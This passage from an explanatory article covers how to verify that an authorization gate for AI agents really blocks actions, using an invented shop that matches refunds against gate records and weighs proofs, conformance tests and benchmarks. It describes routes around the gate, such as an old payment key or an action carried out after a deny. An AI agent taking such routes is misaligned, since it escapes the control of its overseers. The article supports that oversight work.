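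*ZeroGate* (2026), a design for making gates faster, recommends two checks for routes around the gate. The operator first tries to reach the destination directly with the agent's real credentials, then stops the gate and confirms that no other program can carry out the action. The paper reports that its research version would not withstand a hostile program that held its access token.

The denial message alone does not prove that the gate blocked anything. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf counts a test as passed only if there is no outside effect and the block leaves a complete record. Assaraf runs Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, but the standard is sensible. For the shop, it means checking the payment service to confirm that no refund was issued.

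Many teams first run a gate in shadow mode, where it records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. This can reveal tools that lack translations and rules that would obstruct normal work. As *ZeroGate* points out, shadow mode cannot show that the gate prevents an effect.

### 1,000 refunds and 997 records

The tests so far use routes that the tester knows about. To find the others, the shop can start from the effects. Suppose the payment service's own log lists 1,000 refunds for October. For each one, the shop looks for an allow record with the same identifier, order, amount and card. It finds 997, which leaves three to explain. In this invented case, an investigation finds the following:

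| Refund without a matching record | What happened | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| £45 | an employee issued it on the payment service's website | brings that page under the gate, or lists it as a known exception |
| £30 | a retry paid the same customer twice on one allow record | recovers the money and makes retries reuse the identifier |
| £70 | a program used an old payment key | cancels the key and looks for other copies |

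A 99.7% match isn't good enough here, because the old key could have been used to pay out far more than £70 without any check by the gate.

The shop has to match individual refunds, because comparing only totals can miss payments that bypassed the gate. If three allowed refunds had failed at the payment service, the gate's log would contain 1,000 allow records, matching the 1,000 payments even though three of those payments had bypassed the gate. The shop then has to check whether each allow record has a payment. A missing payment usually means that it failed or is still in progress. A payment that matches a *deny* record is more serious, because something carried out an action that the gate had refused.

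The gate's log and the service's log cannot replace each other. Microsoft warns that its toolkit's audit log records attempts and decisions, not whether the action succeeded. A service's log can show whether the action succeeded, but not what the gate decided. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public papers, benchmarks and engineering notes on agents and found that most clearly described the agent's tools and some form of monitoring. But it notes that knowing an agent called a service does not show who authorized the call or whether a check came first.

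The shop should also test the comparison. A manager can issue a one-penny refund to the shop's own card without using the gate, then check whether it appears on the next list of unmatched payments. If it does not, an empty list is little evidence that every refund went through the gate. The log also has to cover every key and account that can issue refunds, because a payment from a forgotten account would be missing from both sides of the comparison.

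This test finds a bypass only after the money has gone, so the shop should include it in its nightly check against the payment service's ledger. It also can't find harm that leaves no entry in a resource's log, such as a false statement to a customer.

### What proofs, conformance tests and benchmarks establish

Unlike a finite set of tests, a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, though those assumptions may leave out much of the real system. The core of *Agenra* has proofs checked in Lean, but the code that translates the policy for the core, the format that carries the data and the program that runs the approved call are trusted without proof. A mistake in any of them can let a forbidden action through without violating a theorem.

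*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) shows why coverage belongs among the assumptions. Its proof relies on a model of everything that can happen while a tool runs. If the agent can delete messages by another route while a tool is reading a mailbox, the model has to include those deletions, so the proof depends on which agent is present. Isolating the agent removes this problem, but someone still has to verify that the isolation is real, which the companies in the 2026 incidents had not done.

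Conformance tests check whether an implementation matches its specification. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* lists 992 of them for ten specifications, including 68 for the policy engine and 157 for audit and compliance. They can catch a new version that evaluates a rule differently from the old one, but they don't check whether the specification suits the shop or whether the shop has loaded its policy.

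Benchmarks show how often attacks succeed and tasks fail on a particular set of cases, which helps when choosing between designs. A low number of failures may say little about rare ones. If a test of *n* independent attempts produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. The integrity test in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* used 120 episodes and eight attacks. Even a perfect score on 120 independent attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of 2.5%, or one in 40. The calculation also assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones, and an attacker has every reason to try something different.

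None of these methods can establish that the shop has found all its payment keys, that the lamp was in the box or that £1,000 is the right limit. Someone has to search for the keys, open the box and decide how much the shop can afford to lose. The shop also needs to repeat the four deployment tests whenever somebody adds a tool, issues a key or changes the policy, because a new key can create a route that did not exist at the last test.
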